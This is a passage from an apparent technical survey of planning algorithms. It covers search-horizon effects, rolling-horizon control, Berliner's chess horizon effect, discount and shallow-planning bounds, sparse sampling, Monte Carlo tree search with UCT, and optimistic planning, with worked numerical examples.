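The best action can depend on the number of steps left even when every reward is within reach. Pardo and colleagues give an example in which a car stuck behind a slow queue has to reach an exit. A safe action advances the car one slot with probability 0.5. Overtaking advances it with probability 0.8 but has a 0.1 chance of a crash that ends the episode. Suppose the car is one slot from the exit, and the only reward is 1 for reaching it. With one step left, overtaking is worth 0.8 and the safe action 0.5. With two steps left, the safe action is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and overtaking, if the car otherwise stays where it is, is worth 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.88. An uncapped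 planner with d = 2 still searches two steps ahead on the last step, so it chooses the safe action and loses 0.3 in expected reward.

Agents trained without observing the time remaining make a similar mistake. Pardo and colleagues trained one with a limit of three steps on a grid that had a goal worth 50 in one corner and a goal worth 20 in another. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and standing still carried none. The agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it had too few steps left to reach it. An agent that also received the remaining time learned to stay put in those cases.

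The cap is appropriate only when the time limit is part of the problem. Pardo and colleagues' clock-aware agent for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, learned to throw itself forward near the end of the episode to gain extra distance. This is the best policy for a task that really ends there, but a robot that has to keep hopping would fall. If the limit exists only to restart training periodically, the return at the end of an episode should include an estimate of the rewards that would have followed. An agent trained this way on 200-step episodes hopped for at least a million steps, about two hours.

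### Replanning at every step

In receding-horizon control, also called rolling-horizon control, the search horizon moves one step forward each time the planner replans. Chang (2022), in *On Supervised On-line Rolling-Horizon Control for Infinite-Horizon Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, gives the standard form for infinite-horizon problems. The controller solves a d-step version of the problem, which yields one rule for each number of steps remaining. At every step, it uses only the rule for d steps remaining.

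The later moves of each plan therefore come from rules that the controller never applies. At the second step, the controller plans d steps ahead again, and the new plan may have little in common with the old one. Replanning can help, as it does for the d = 1 walker, whose third search finds a prize that the first two missed.

It can also mean that the planner never does what it plans. Remove the prize at position 5, so that entering 5 ends the episode with nothing, and start the walker at position 1 with H = 4 and γ = 1. The 3 is one step to the left. An uncapped planner with d = 3 produces this episode:

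| Position | Steps left | Best plan | Return of the plan | Move played |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | right, left, left | 3 | right |
| 2 | 3 | left, left | 3 | left |
| 1 | 2 | right, left, left | 3 | right |
| 2 | 1 | left, left | 3 | left |

The walker never collects the reward of 3, even though every plan the search makes includes collecting it. At position 1, taking the reward now and taking it after a detour through position 2 have the same value in the search, and the tie rule picks the detour. Two steps later the walker is back at position 1 with the same tie, so without a deadline it would go back and forth forever.

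With the cap, the first two moves are the same, but at the third move only two steps remain. The detour takes three, so going left is the only plan that earns a reward, and the walker collects the 3 on its third move. A discount of 0.9 makes it collect at once, because 3 now is worth more than 3 × 0.81 = 2.43 after the detour. If the planner adds a discount only to break ties, γ must be close enough to 1 that its other choices don't change (above 0.3 at the start of the original walk). The planner can also keep its old plan unless a new one is strictly better. Even without a cap, the walker would then finish its first detour and collect the 3 on the third move.

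For a large class of problems, replanning with a cap never does worse than the first plan promised. Suppose rewards are never negative, and let $v_k(s)$ be the value that a k-step search with zero leaf scores returns at state s. A longer search can copy the plan of a shorter one and add a step that costs nothing, so $v_{d-1}(s') \le v_d(s')$. If the planner's move earns r and leads to s′, then

$$v_d(s) = r + \gamma v_{d-1}(s') \le r + \gamma v_d(s')$$

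The value promised now is at most the reward received now plus the discounted value promised at the next state. Chaining this over the H moves of an episode that starts at $s_0$ gives

$$v_d(s_0) \le r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{H-1} r_H + \gamma^{H} v_d(s_H)$$

The last term is what the planner still expects to collect when time runs out. For the uncapped walker that went back and forth, the line reads 3 ≤ 0 + 3. With a cap, the search depth shrinks along with the clock once n falls to d, and the last term becomes 0. The return is then at least the value of the first plan. (With random moves the same argument holds on average.)

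In the original walk, the first plans for d = 1 to 4 are worth 0, 3, 10 and 10. Each value is a guaranteed minimum for the return, and these minimums never fall as d grows. The return itself can fall, as it does from d = 1 to d = 2, because the return at d = 1 was far above its minimum.

The argument holds only if rewards are never negative. If the next step can bring a penalty, extending a plan may lower its total reward, and a planner can raise the value its search computes by delaying the penalty until just after the search stops.

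### The horizon effect in chess programs

Chess programs of the 1960s and 1970s regularly made errors because their search stopped at a limited depth. Berliner named this the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (1973) and worked through cases in detail in his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974). The best programs of the time searched about five ply deep, where a ply is one move by one player. They scored the position at the end of each line with a formula that mostly counted pieces. Because that count is misleading in the middle of an exchange, programs first ran a quiescence search, which followed captures until none was worth making.

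In Berliner's main example, a pawn attacks White's bishop. If the bishop retreats, another pawn advances and traps it. A three-ply search covers the retreat, the pawn advance and any White move, and the quiescence search then shows the bishop being captured. The program looks for something better and finds a pawn push that threatens a knight. Black takes the pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three plies. Black's next move, the pawn advance that traps the bishop, isn't a capture, so the quiescence search never tries it. The program scores the line as the loss of one pawn and plays it.

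On the next turn the bishop is still threatened, and the program trades a rook for a bishop to push the loss past its search horizon again. With the usual values (pawn 1, bishop 3, rook 5), the program would have lost 3 points by giving up the threatened bishop at the start. Instead it loses 1 point on the first delay, 2 on the second, and 3 when the bishop falls, for a total of 6. Berliner had seen programs do this for five or six moves in a row and turn a clearly better position into a hopeless one.

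The horizon effect was still keeping chess computers from winning games in the 1980s. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 magazine article, shows a position that Black wins easily by letting a rook be captured. Many programs instead gave up four pawns, one after another, to delay the loss of the rook, and ended with a draw. Opponents who knew of this weakness could exploit it. In another of Friedel's positions, White is losing but can capture a trapped knight. If White captures it at once, the machine goes on to win. Friedel moved the king away instead, and the machine sacrificed two pawns to "save" the knight, which let White draw.

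Berliner called these cases the negative horizon effect, in which a program gives something up to delay a loss. He also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes a small gain within its search horizon and so loses a larger one beyond it. In one position, White can advance a pawn at once and force Black to give up a knight to stop it. If White made two quiet bishop moves first, the pawn would become a queen and Black would have no chance to stop it. A three-ply search finds the gain of the knight but not the queen, so the program advances the pawn at once. The d = 2 walker makes the same mistake when it takes the 3.

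The programmer Richard Greenblatt had tried searching two ply further along any line that became the new favourite, to check that its advantage lasted. This is enough in the bishop example, because the extra moves reveal that the pawn still traps the bishop. Berliner objected that the check misses threats that take two or more moves to carry out, and that searching deeper in general just moves the horizon, leaving other threats beyond it. His own program, CAPS-II, had no fixed depth. It applied the same rules throughout the search and stopped a line when its tactical questions were settled. It regularly reached ten ply by considering very few moves at each position, and it solved many tactical problems that its rivals could not, but it played weaker chess overall.

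Berliner's diagnosis has held up better than his forecast that the tree-searching programs of his day could not be extended to master strength. Programs that search to a limited depth have since gone far beyond that level. In 2020 Friedel tried the rook position on a modern JavaScript engine, which won easily with a thousandth of a second per move. Faster computers and selective extensions have moved the horizon so far out that few threats of practical interest lie beyond it, but they have not removed it. Chess gives no reward until the game ends and has no discount, so a search that stops even one step short of the end has no guarantee unless its leaf scores are good.

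### How much a discounted search leaves out

With a discount factor below 1 there is such a guarantee even when leaves score 0, because rewards far enough away hardly count. Suppose every reward lies between 0 and $R_{max}$ and the problem has no end. A search of depth d includes the first d rewards and ignores the rest, which are worth at most

$$\sum_{k=d+1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-1} R_{max} = \gamma^{d}\,\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma}$$

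Branch and bound uses this neglected tail as its upper bound on the unexplored part of a branch. The search maximises over the first d steps, so the optimal policy earns at most $v_d(s)$ in those steps, and V\* exceeds $v_d$ by no more than the tail.

That only compares two numbers at the root. The lookahead policy's own return is what matters, and the chain of inequalities from the previous part supplies it. With no time limit, the leftover term $\gamma^{H} v_d(s_H)$ shrinks to nothing as H grows, so the lookahead policy returns at least $v_d$:

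$$V^{*}(s) - \gamma^{d}\,\frac{R_{max}}{1-\gamma} \;\le\; v_d(s) \;\le\; V^{\pi}(s) \;\le\; V^{*}(s)$$

The policy therefore loses at most the neglected tail. A similar result holds for problems that minimise cost until a system first reaches some set of states. For these, *Stochastic control up to a hitting time* (2008) gives the same bound on the loss of the rolling-horizon policy as on the gap between the full and truncated values. Chang states the general result that, for any leaf estimate, the loss is of order $\gamma^d$ times the largest error in the estimates.

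To keep the tail below ε, the planner needs

$$d \ge \frac{\ln\left(\dfrac{R_{max}}{\varepsilon\,(1-\gamma)}\right)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}$$

With $R_{max}$ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 44 steps for γ = 0.9 and 688 for γ = 0.99. Part of the difference comes from holding ε fixed while the largest possible return grows. The last column below instead limits the loss to 1 per cent of that maximum.

| γ | Largest possible return | Depth for ε = 0.1 | Depth for 1 per cent of the maximum |
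|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 688 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,206 | 4,603 |

The required search depth grows slowly as ε shrinks, but quickly as γ approaches 1. Making ε ten times smaller adds 22 steps at γ = 0.9 and 229 at γ = 0.99. *Simulation Based Algorithms for Markov Decision Processes and Multi-Action Restless Bandits* (2020) also sets the length of a rolling horizon from ε, the discount factor and $R_{max}$, and notes that this kind of bound is tight only when the discount factor is well away from 1.

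Exhaustive search is infeasible even at the smaller depths, since two actions over 44 steps give about 18 trillion sequences. Merging repeated states makes the calculation feasible if few distinct states are reachable. Otherwise, the bound mainly shows that discounting alone gives no useful guarantee for a search of practical depth.

The bound can't be improved without further assumptions. Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. The first leads to no rewards. The second gives no reward for d steps, counting the step through the door, and then $R_{max}$ on every step. A depth-d search scores both doors at 0, and if the tie rule picks the first, the loss is exactly the neglected tail.

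In most problems the tail is smaller than that. If the only reward is at most R and comes at the end of the episode, the tail is at most $\gamma^d R$, because the search can miss only one reward. For γ = 0.99, R = 1 and ε = 0.1, the required depth falls from 688 to 230.

### When looking less far ahead costs little

A two-door problem is hard because one early choice decides the outcome and nothing nearby indicates which choice is right. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari (2016) look for properties that rule out such cases. They assume an exact model and bound the loss from shallow planning by quantities that depend on the rewards, the transitions, or both. Some of the bounds are tight, and tests on randomly generated MDPs agree with their qualitative predictions.

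In this work, a "shallow" planner uses a discount factor $\gamma_p$ smaller than the γ used to judge its results, rather than cutting the search off at a fixed depth. This amounts to a search horizon of random length, where the planner continues to each further step with probability $\gamma_p/\gamma$. For γ = 0.99 and $\gamma_p$ = 0.9, the horizon averages 11 steps.

Two of the quantities have simple definitions. The value-function variation κ is the largest difference between the optimal values of any two states, computed with $\gamma_p$. It is small if no state is much worse to be in than any other. The action variation δ measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state. For each state and each pair of actions, one adds up the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities, and δ is the largest total. It runs from 0, when actions have no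 influence on what comes next, to 2, when two actions can lead to entirely different states. The loss is at most

$$\kappa \cdot \frac{\gamma - \gamma_p}{1-\gamma} \cdot \frac{\delta/2}{1-\gamma(1-\delta/2)}$$

If δ is 0, the loss is 0. The planner can always take the action with the best immediate reward, because nothing it does affects the future. An example is a website whose recommendations today don't change how visitors respond tomorrow.

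Halving κ halves the bound. Weak influence over the next state (a small δ/2) helps only when it is weak compared with 1 − γ, because small influences add up over a long horizon. With γ = 0.99, $\gamma_p$ = 0.9 and κ = 1, the bound is 9 when δ/2 is 1, 8.3 when it is 0.1, 4.5 when it is 0.01 and 0.8 when it is 0.001. For most problems a small κ is the more realistic hope, because mistakes do little harm if the agent can soon get back to a good position.

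The walk has neither property. Its moves are deterministic, so δ = 2, and the values run from 0 for a finished episode to 10 next to the larger prize. Without the time limit, and with γ = 0.99 and $\gamma_p$ = 0.9, the bound is 10 × 9 = 90, far more than the walker could collect. The true loss is 0 because every discount factor above about 0.67 gives the same policy. Even from position 1, the farthest from the larger prize, going right is best whenever 10γ³ exceeds 3.

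In a problem with finitely many states and actions, such a threshold always exists and is called the Blackwell discount factor. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, use it to tighten the bound by computing the action variation only over states where the shallow and long-horizon policies choose different actions. Once $\gamma_p$ passes the threshold, there are no such states and the bound falls to 0, which is correct for the walk. But computing the bound requires the long-horizon policy, which the planner was trying to avoid working out. The result explains why shallow planning works where it does, but is little help in choosing $\gamma_p$ beforehand.

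Their main extension is to partial observability, where the agent receives an observation that may fit several states, and acts on a summary of its past observations and actions. They assume that the summary keeps all the information about the current state that the full history contains. Measured over summaries, the action variation can't be larger than it is over the true states. The value-function variation obeys

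$$\kappa_{\text{summary}} \le \frac{\lVert b - b' \rVert_1}{2}\,\left(\kappa_{\text{state}} + \Delta\right)$$

Here b and b′ are the probability distributions over states for the two summaries whose distributions differ most, and Δ is the value lost by acting on summaries instead of states. Summaries average the values of states that look alike, which shrinks the differences that made long planning worthwhile. For example, if two states worth 2 and 10 look alike and are equally likely, the agent faces one situation worth 6. The guarantee is weak in practice because the first factor is often 1 and Δ can be large.

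Lefebvre and Durand tested the idea on 10,000 random MDPs with ten states, two actions and three possible successors for each action. They merged the ten states into eight, six, four, two and one observation. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as they merged more states, and with a single observation, looking only at the immediate reward was optimal. The average loss from a short horizon was at most a few per cent of the optimal value, and it shrank as observations became coarser. Random MDPs are an easy test, though, because their rewards are spread evenly over states and actions, and they seldom contain anything like the two doors or a move that ends the episode for a small reward.

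A second experiment trained agents to balance a pole on a cart, with five discount factors and three levels of sensor noise, ten agents for each combination. Without noise, the largest discount factor, 0.98, did best. With moderate noise a smaller one could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. Lefebvre and Durand take the result with moderate noise as support for their theory, but the theory can explain only part of it. With an exact model and a summary that loses no information, a shorter horizon can match a longer one but never beat it. Any actual gain has to come from the learning, where errors in the agent's estimates grow with the horizon. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, by Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, had already explained this effect for models estimated from data.

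## Random outcomes and a limited number of simulator calls

In the walk, every action has exactly one result. When an action can have several, the search has to average over the possible next states before it compares actions:

$$Q_d(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\left[\,r + \gamma V_{d-1}(s')\,\right], \qquad V_d(s) = \max_a Q_d(s,a)$$

The tree now alternates between decision nodes, where the planner chooses an action and the backup takes the maximum, and chance nodes, where the outcome is random and the backup takes the average. The proof that a deep enough search is optimal still works if the future value is averaged over the random outcomes.

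Suppose each move slips with probability 0.2 and goes the opposite way. From position 2 with four steps remaining, the best policy starts by going right and has an expected value of 5.98. If that move slips and the walker lands on position 1, the walker should go for the 3, because doing so has an expected value of 2.78, compared with 2.14 for heading right again. If the move succeeds, the walker should keep going right. A fixed sequence of moves can't change depending on whether the first move slips, and the best one (right, right, right, left) has an expected value of only 5.39.

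A plan under uncertainty is a tree of choices, with one choice for each situation that might arise. Control theorists call such a plan closed-loop, and a fixed sequence of actions open-loop. *Optimistic Planning for Markov Decision Processes* makes the same distinction. Over four steps with two actions and two outcomes, there are 16 open-loop plans but up to 32,768 closed-loop plans, since each closed-loop plan contains up to 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 choices. The search doesn't have to list them all, because it can choose the action at each decision node separately.

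### Seeing the coin before calling it

A simulator gets its random outcomes from a random number generator. A complete copy of the simulator includes the generator, which makes it easy to make a serious planning error.

Suppose an agent can take a safe action with a reward of 1 or bet on a coin toss. The bet gives 1.5 if the agent guesses correctly and 0 otherwise, so its expected reward is 0.75 for either guess. The planner copies the simulator and tries heads in one copy and tails in the other. Both copies have the same random number generator in the same state, so the coin lands the same way in both and one of the guesses wins. The backup takes the maximum and values the bet at 1.5. The agent therefore bets, and its average reward with the real coin is 0.75.

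Repeating the search with other seeds doesn't help if the planner takes the maximum within each seed, because every seed gives 1.5. In the slippery walk, the same planner would value the start at 10, because its search would reveal in advance which moves were going to slip, and it could choose left whenever a slip would carry it right.

The remedy is to draw fresh random numbers for every simulated step, average the results for each action, and only then take the maximum. A planner that returns to a state by resetting the simulator with a fixed seed and replaying its actions has to change the seed once it reaches that state.

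A milder form of the error remains when the planner averages over too few draws. If it tosses a fresh coin once for each call, heads or tails, at least one call wins in three searches out of four, and the planner wrongly prefers the bet. With ten tosses for each call, it makes this mistake in about 31 per cent of searches, and with a hundred, in less than one in a thousand.

The same ordering problem arises when it is unclear which of several models is right and the planner maximises the worst-case return. Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, point out that the planner must fix the whole plan before it looks for the worst model. For example, if the coin always lands heads under one model and always lands tails under another, the best plan under each model earns 1.5. A planner that optimises within each model first therefore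 calculates that the bet guarantees 1.5. But either call earns nothing under one of the models, so the bet guarantees 0.

### Sparse sampling

A generative model gives no probabilities to average with, so Kearns and colleagues replace the exact average with an average over C sampled next states:

```
search(state, depth):
    if the episode has ended at state, or depth = 0:
        return 0, no action
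    best_value = −infinity
    for each action in legal_actions(state):
        total = 0
        repeat C times:
            next_state, reward = step(copy of state, action)
            future, _ = search(next_state, depth − 1)
            total = total + reward + γ × future
        if total / C > best_value:
            best_value, best_action = total / C, action
    return best_value, best_action
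```

Each call to step uses fresh random numbers. With k actions and C calls per action, every expanded state in the tree has kC successors, so the running time for depth d is of order $(kC)^d$. If the problem is deterministic, C = 1 is enough and the procedure is the same as exhaustive search.

The main theorem of Kearns and colleagues applies to any discounted problem whose rewards are at most $R_{max}$ in size. For any tolerance ε, the policy loses at most ε compared with an optimal one, from every state, if the planner uses

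$$d = \left\lceil \log_\gamma \frac{\lambda}{V_{max}} \right\rceil, \qquad C = \frac{V_{max}^2}{\lambda^2}\left(2d \ln\frac{k\,d\,V_{max}^2}{\lambda^2} + \ln\frac{R_{max}}{\lambda}\right)$$

where $V_{max} = R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$ is the largest possible return and $\lambda = \varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/4$ is the sampling error that the proof allows at each node. The number of states appears nowhere in these formulas.

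It drops out because the planner needs only one number from each set of samples. A hundred draws from a million equally likely next states reveal almost nothing about the full distribution, since they touch at most a hundred of the million. But they give a fair estimate of the average value, just as an opinion poll of a thousand people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. A standard bound on averages (the Chernoff bound) puts the chance of an error above λ at no more than

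$$e^{-\lambda^2 C / V_{max}^2}$$

which depends on the range of the values and not on how many next states there are.

The rest of the proof bounds the errors, starting at the bottom of the tree. If the estimates at one level are off by at most α, those one level up are off by at most γ(λ + α), because sampling adds λ and discounting shrinks the total. The errors therefore level off near λ/(1−γ) instead of growing with depth. The tree has up to $(kC)^d$ estimates, and all of them have to be accurate at once. The chance of a bad estimate falls exponentially in C, so C has to grow only roughly in proportion to d, which produces the term with 2d. Finally, a policy that loses at most β at each decision loses at most β/(1−γ) in total.

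Suppose there are two actions, γ = 0.9, $R_{max}$ = 1 and ε = 1, which is a tenth of the largest possible return. Then λ is 0.0025, the depth is 79 and C is about 5.5 × 10¹⁰, so the bound on the running time is about 10⁸⁷² steps for one decision. An exact planner needs a depth of only 22 for the same tolerance. The extra 57 levels come from the allowance for accumulated errors.

Kearns and colleagues describe two ways to reduce the running time. Deep levels matter less because of the discount, so the planner can draw $\gamma^{2i}C$ samples at depth i. This increases the error only slightly and reduces the running time to its square root, here about 10⁴³⁶. The planner can also merge copies of a state at the same level, as in the deterministic search. If only N₀ states are reachable, no level then contains more than N₀ states.

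### A reward hidden in one leaf

Kearns and colleagues also prove that a planner with only a generative model cannot avoid exponential growth in simulator calls as depth increases. They use a binary tree of depth d in which each action leads deterministically to a different state. One leaf, chosen at random, has reward $R_{max}$, and all other rewards are zero. Calls elsewhere in the tree give no information about where that leaf is, so a planner needs on the order of $2^d$ calls to find it. They set d to the depth at which discounting reduces the reward to ε. For γ = 0.9, $R_{max}$ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 22 levels, or 4 million calls.

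This example has no randomness. Random outcomes make a search tree wider, but the exponent in the lower bound comes from depth alone. The upper bound is far larger than the lower bound, at about 10¹³³⁷ steps when ε = 0.1. The lower bound grows as a power of 1/ε, while the upper bound grows faster than any power. Kearns and colleagues left open which bound is closer to the truth.

### Sharing next states between actions

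Sparse sampling draws C separate next states for every action at every state, so the number of states grows by a factor of kC at each level. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (Lev-Yehudi and Indelman, 2026) draws one set of C next states at each depth and uses it for all the states and actions in the layer above. With two actions, ten levels and C = 100, the planner samples 1,000 states instead of about 10²³.

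The planner draws all the states in a layer from one sampling distribution, so it has to correct for different actions leading to different states. It weights each sampled state by the probability that the action leads there, divided by the probability of drawing that state from the sampling distribution. Suppose a layer holds three states with values 2, 6 and 10, and the planner uses them to evaluate both going left and going right. If going left gives them weights 2, 1 and 0, its estimated value is (2 × 2 + 1 × 6)/3 ≈ 3.3. If going right gives them weights 0, 1 and 2, its estimated value is (1 × 6 + 2 × 10)/3 ≈ 8.7.

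The weights require the transition probabilities themselves, which a generative model doesn't supply. They also have to stay moderate. Let w be the largest weight that any action can give any state. For a finite set of actions and exact leaf values, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman prove that the planner's first action is within ε of the best, with high probability, after a number of samples of order

$$\frac{R_{max}^2\,w^2\,d^5}{\varepsilon^2}$$

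up to logarithms. This is polynomial in d as long as w is. In the hidden-leaf problem w can't stay small, because each action leads to a state of its own and a shared layer would have to contain all of them. The two results are therefore compatible.

Polynomial growth can still be steep. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman give an example in which the state moves a limited distance per step and the planner samples uniformly from the states within reach. In n dimensions, w grows as $d^n$ and the number of samples as $d^{5+2n}$. Doubling the depth multiplies the number of samples by 128 in one dimension and by about 131,000 in six.

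The weights don't exist for the many simulators that are deterministic or add noise to only some of the variables. For these, the method treats each transition as slightly blurred. This biases the estimates, but the bias shrinks with the blur if nearby states have similar values. The theory also covers continuous actions if the sampled actions usually include one close to the best.

The experiments compare the method with two tree searches that add actions and next states to a node gradually as its visits increase. The first task is to keep an object near a target in a rotating frame, for at most 50 steps and a return of at most 50. All the planners used a simple feedback controller as a guide, and faster rotation made that guide worse. The average returns over 100 episodes were:

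| Planner | Time per decision | No rotation | Rotation 0.9 | Rotation 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback controller alone | none | 48.9 | 42.5 | 4.3 |
| Graph Sparse Sampling | 0.2 to 0.7 s | 48.2 | 46.8 | 37.3 |
| Tree search, short budget | about 0.03 s | 48.2 | 45.9 | 26.1 |
| Tree search, long budget | about 1 s | 48.0 | 46.5 | 39.2 |

At the fastest rotation, the tree search with the long budget did as well as Graph Sparse Sampling within the margin of error. Graph Sparse Sampling drew 13.7 million simulated states per decision, and the tree search used about a tenth as many or fewer.

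Graph Sparse Sampling showed its clearest gain in a simulated moon landing, where it earned a return of 78.6 with 0.05 seconds per decision. The tree searches earned between 68.7 and 74.4 with budgets from 0.01 to 1 second. But with its smallest budget, Graph Sparse Sampling crashed in 4% of landings and averaged 30.8. On a two-joint robot arm, it raised a simple controller's return from −9.4 to about −6.1, but Lev-Yehudi and Indelman did not test tree search on that task.

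These comparisons don't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the hardware, because Graph Sparse Sampling ran on a graphics processor and the tree searches ran on an ordinary one, as suits each method. The planner also used heuristics that the theory doesn't cover. It used far fewer samples too. For 20 steps, two actions, rewards up to 1, w = 5, ε = 1 and a 10 per cent chance of failure, the proof requires about 3.3 billion states per layer, and the experiments used 256 to 2,048. Lev-Yehudi and Indelman note that they didn't isolate how performance changes with the horizon, so only the proof supports the polynomial growth.

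### Monte Carlo tree search

Both sampling methods above decide in advance how many samples each node gets. If a planner could tell early that half the actions at every level were poor, it could drop them and cut the work by a factor of $2^d$. Kocsis and Szepesvári (2006), in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, build a planner on this idea. They wanted it to give a reasonable answer whenever it is stopped, and the best answer if it runs long enough.

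Monte Carlo tree search builds its tree one simulated episode at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. Starting from the current state, follow the tree downwards, choosing an action at each state by a selection rule and letting the simulator produce the next state.
2. On reaching a state that isn't in the tree, add it.
3. Score the new state, usually with a playout, which continues the episode under a simple policy.
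4. Pass the total reward back along the path, updating the visit count and the average return of each action taken.

When the time runs out, the planner plays the action that looks best at the root. The standard descriptions don't specify how to pick this action, as *Simple Regret Optimization in Online Planning for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) notes, and programs use different rules.

The selection rule has to balance two needs. The planner should return to actions that look good, to measure them precisely, and it should keep testing actions that look bad, in case early samples misled it. Statisticians study this as the bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Kocsis and Szepesvári apply a known bandit rule, UCB1, separately at every state in the tree, and call the result UCT. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, it picks the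 action with the highest value of

$$\bar{Q}(s,a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(s)}{N(s,a)}}$$

where $\bar{Q}(s,a)$ is the average return so far, N(s) the number of visits to the state and N(s,a) the number of times the planner has tried the action there. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the planner tries the action and slowly grows while the planner neglects it.

Suppose the walk's rewards are divided by 10 and the planner has run 100 episodes. The 90 that went right first averaged 0.8, and the 10 that went left first averaged 0.2. Right scores 0.8 + 0.32 = 1.12 and left scores 0.2 + 0.96 = 1.16, so the next episode goes left. If the average for left stays at 0.2, its score then drops to just below 1.12, and the planner goes right again.

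This backup sets a state's value to the average over all the episodes that passed through it, including those that tried poor actions, instead of taking a maximum. The average approaches the maximum only because the rule sends a growing share of episodes to the best action. Kocsis and Szepesvári prove that, for a problem with a fixed number of steps and a bonus scaled up for the length of the episode, the error in the root's value after n episodes shrinks in proportion to log(n)/n, and the probability of choosing the wrong action falls to zero.

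Kocsis and Szepesvári tested UCT on 200 random two-player game trees, with 200 runs on each. UCT found the right move after a number of episodes on the order of $b^{d/2}$, the same growth rate as alpha-beta. Sampling actions uniformly did much worse and levelled off at a substantial failure rate. This is expected because uniform sampling measures the value of each move under random play, and the best move under random play isn't always the best move.

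### A search horizon that varies by branch

An exhaustive search explores every line to the same depth d, while Monte Carlo tree search goes deep along promising lines and stays shallow elsewhere. With two actions per state and 1,000 states in the tree, a uniform tree is about 9 levels deep, whereas a selective one might follow a single line for 30 levels and stop at 4 on others.

The planner can still limit the search depth. Kocsis and Szepesvári cut episodes at a fixed depth or deepen the search in phases. In their experiments, they approximated phased deepening by stopping an episode at a state with a probability that falls as visits to that state increase, so early episodes end near the root and later ones go deeper. The number of steps remaining still limits the length of every simulated episode, as it limits d in an exhaustive search.

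The discount bound from the exhaustive search depends on the shallowest unfinished branch, because that is where the planner may have missed the most reward. The average branch length is therefore a poor indicator of the guarantee. With γ = 0.9 and rewards up to 1, a branch that stops at depth 4 can leave out up to 0.9⁴ × 10 ≈ 6.6 of discounted reward, however deep the rest of the tree goes.

### Where UCT is slow

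UCT's guarantee holds only in the limit, and convergence can take extremely long. Its bonus comes from a bound for independent samples from a fixed distribution. In a tree, the distribution of returns from a state changes as the search changes its choices further down, so the bonus may not be a true upper bound. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (Coquelin and Munos, 2007) explains this problem and gives the first proof that UCT can perform extremely badly. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects an oversight in that proof for rewards between 0 and 1.

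In one example, an agent moves along a chain of D steps and can stop or continue at each one. Stopping at the first step gives a reward of 1 − 1/D, stopping at the second gives 1 − 2/D, and so on down to 0 at the last step. Continuing to the end gives 1. Until the search reaches the end, every sample from further along the chain has a lower reward than stopping now, so the estimates at each state favor stopping. To reach the end once, the exploration bonus has to outweigh this preference at every step in the same episode, and the number of visits needed at one level grows exponentially with the number needed at the level below.

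Orseau and Munos derive lower bounds for three selection rules. One of them is the rule that AlphaGo's successors use, which scales the bonus by the probabilities of a trained policy, here set equal. Their formulas give these minimum numbers of episodes before the search first finds the prize:

| Selection rule | Chain length D | Episodes needed, at least | Leaves in a full binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
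| UCT | 16 | 8 × 10¹³ | 65,536 |
| UCT | 18 | a number with almost 3 trillion digits | 262,144 |
| AlphaZero rule | 20 | 10⁷⁷ | 1.0 million |
| UCT with a larger, polynomial bonus | 32 | 10³⁰⁸ | 4.3 billion |

The paper's worked examples are more extreme, such as 10¹⁰⁰ episodes for the polynomial bonus at D = 25, where the formula gives only 65,536. The published figures match the formulas if one evaluates the base-2 logarithms as natural logarithms, so the paper seems to contain an error, which doesn't affect the growth rates.

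A plain breadth-first search finds the prize in every row of the table. A deterministic planner could also escape the trap by never revisiting a finished branch, which Orseau and Munos rule out by assuming an infinite tree. The chain is artificial, but problems where rewards get worse before they get much better are fairly common.

A more general objection to UCT is that UCB1 limits the total reward lost while exploring. That loss matters to a gambler who pays for every play, but a planner loses nothing when a simulated episode goes badly. Only the quality of the action it finally plays matters, so it can explore more than UCB1 does. In *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, Domshlak and Feldman acknowledge that UCT is behind most of the recent successes of Monte Carlo search, but argue that it is unlikely to be the best fit for choosing actions online.

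### Optimistic planning

When the problem is deterministic, a planner can choose its simulator calls using true upper bounds instead of statistical ones. The optimistic planner of Hren and Munos always expands the leaf with the highest branch-and-bound upper bound. When the budget runs out, it plays the first action of the sequence that collected the largest discounted reward.

The walk gives at most one reward, which is at most 10, so an unfinished leaf after h steps has b = 10γ^h. At γ = 0.9, the planner expands the start and finds two leaves with b = 9. It expands both and finds the 3, worth 2.7 after discounting, and three unfinished leaves with b = 8.1. If it expands position 4 next, it finds the 10, worth 8.1. No other leaf can beat that, so the planner can stop after 8 simulator steps, without a search horizon chosen in advance.

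The method needs to know the largest possible reward. A guess that is too low makes b an invalid bound, and a guess that is too high makes the planner spread its budget too widely. Bartlett, Gabillon and colleagues (2019), in *Scale-free adaptive planning for deterministic dynamics & discounted rewards*, remove this requirement with a simple rule. The planner works through the depths in order, and at each depth h it expands about $h_{max}/h$ of the leaves with the highest u, where

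$$h_{max} = \left\lfloor \frac{n}{1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}} \right\rfloor$$

and n is the budget of expansions. Leaves at the same depth have the same unknown future, so any bonus for it would be equal for all of them and wouldn't change their order. With n = 1,000, $h_{max}$ is 133. The planner expands up to 44 leaves at depth 3, 13 at depth 10 and a single one at each depth from 67 to 133.

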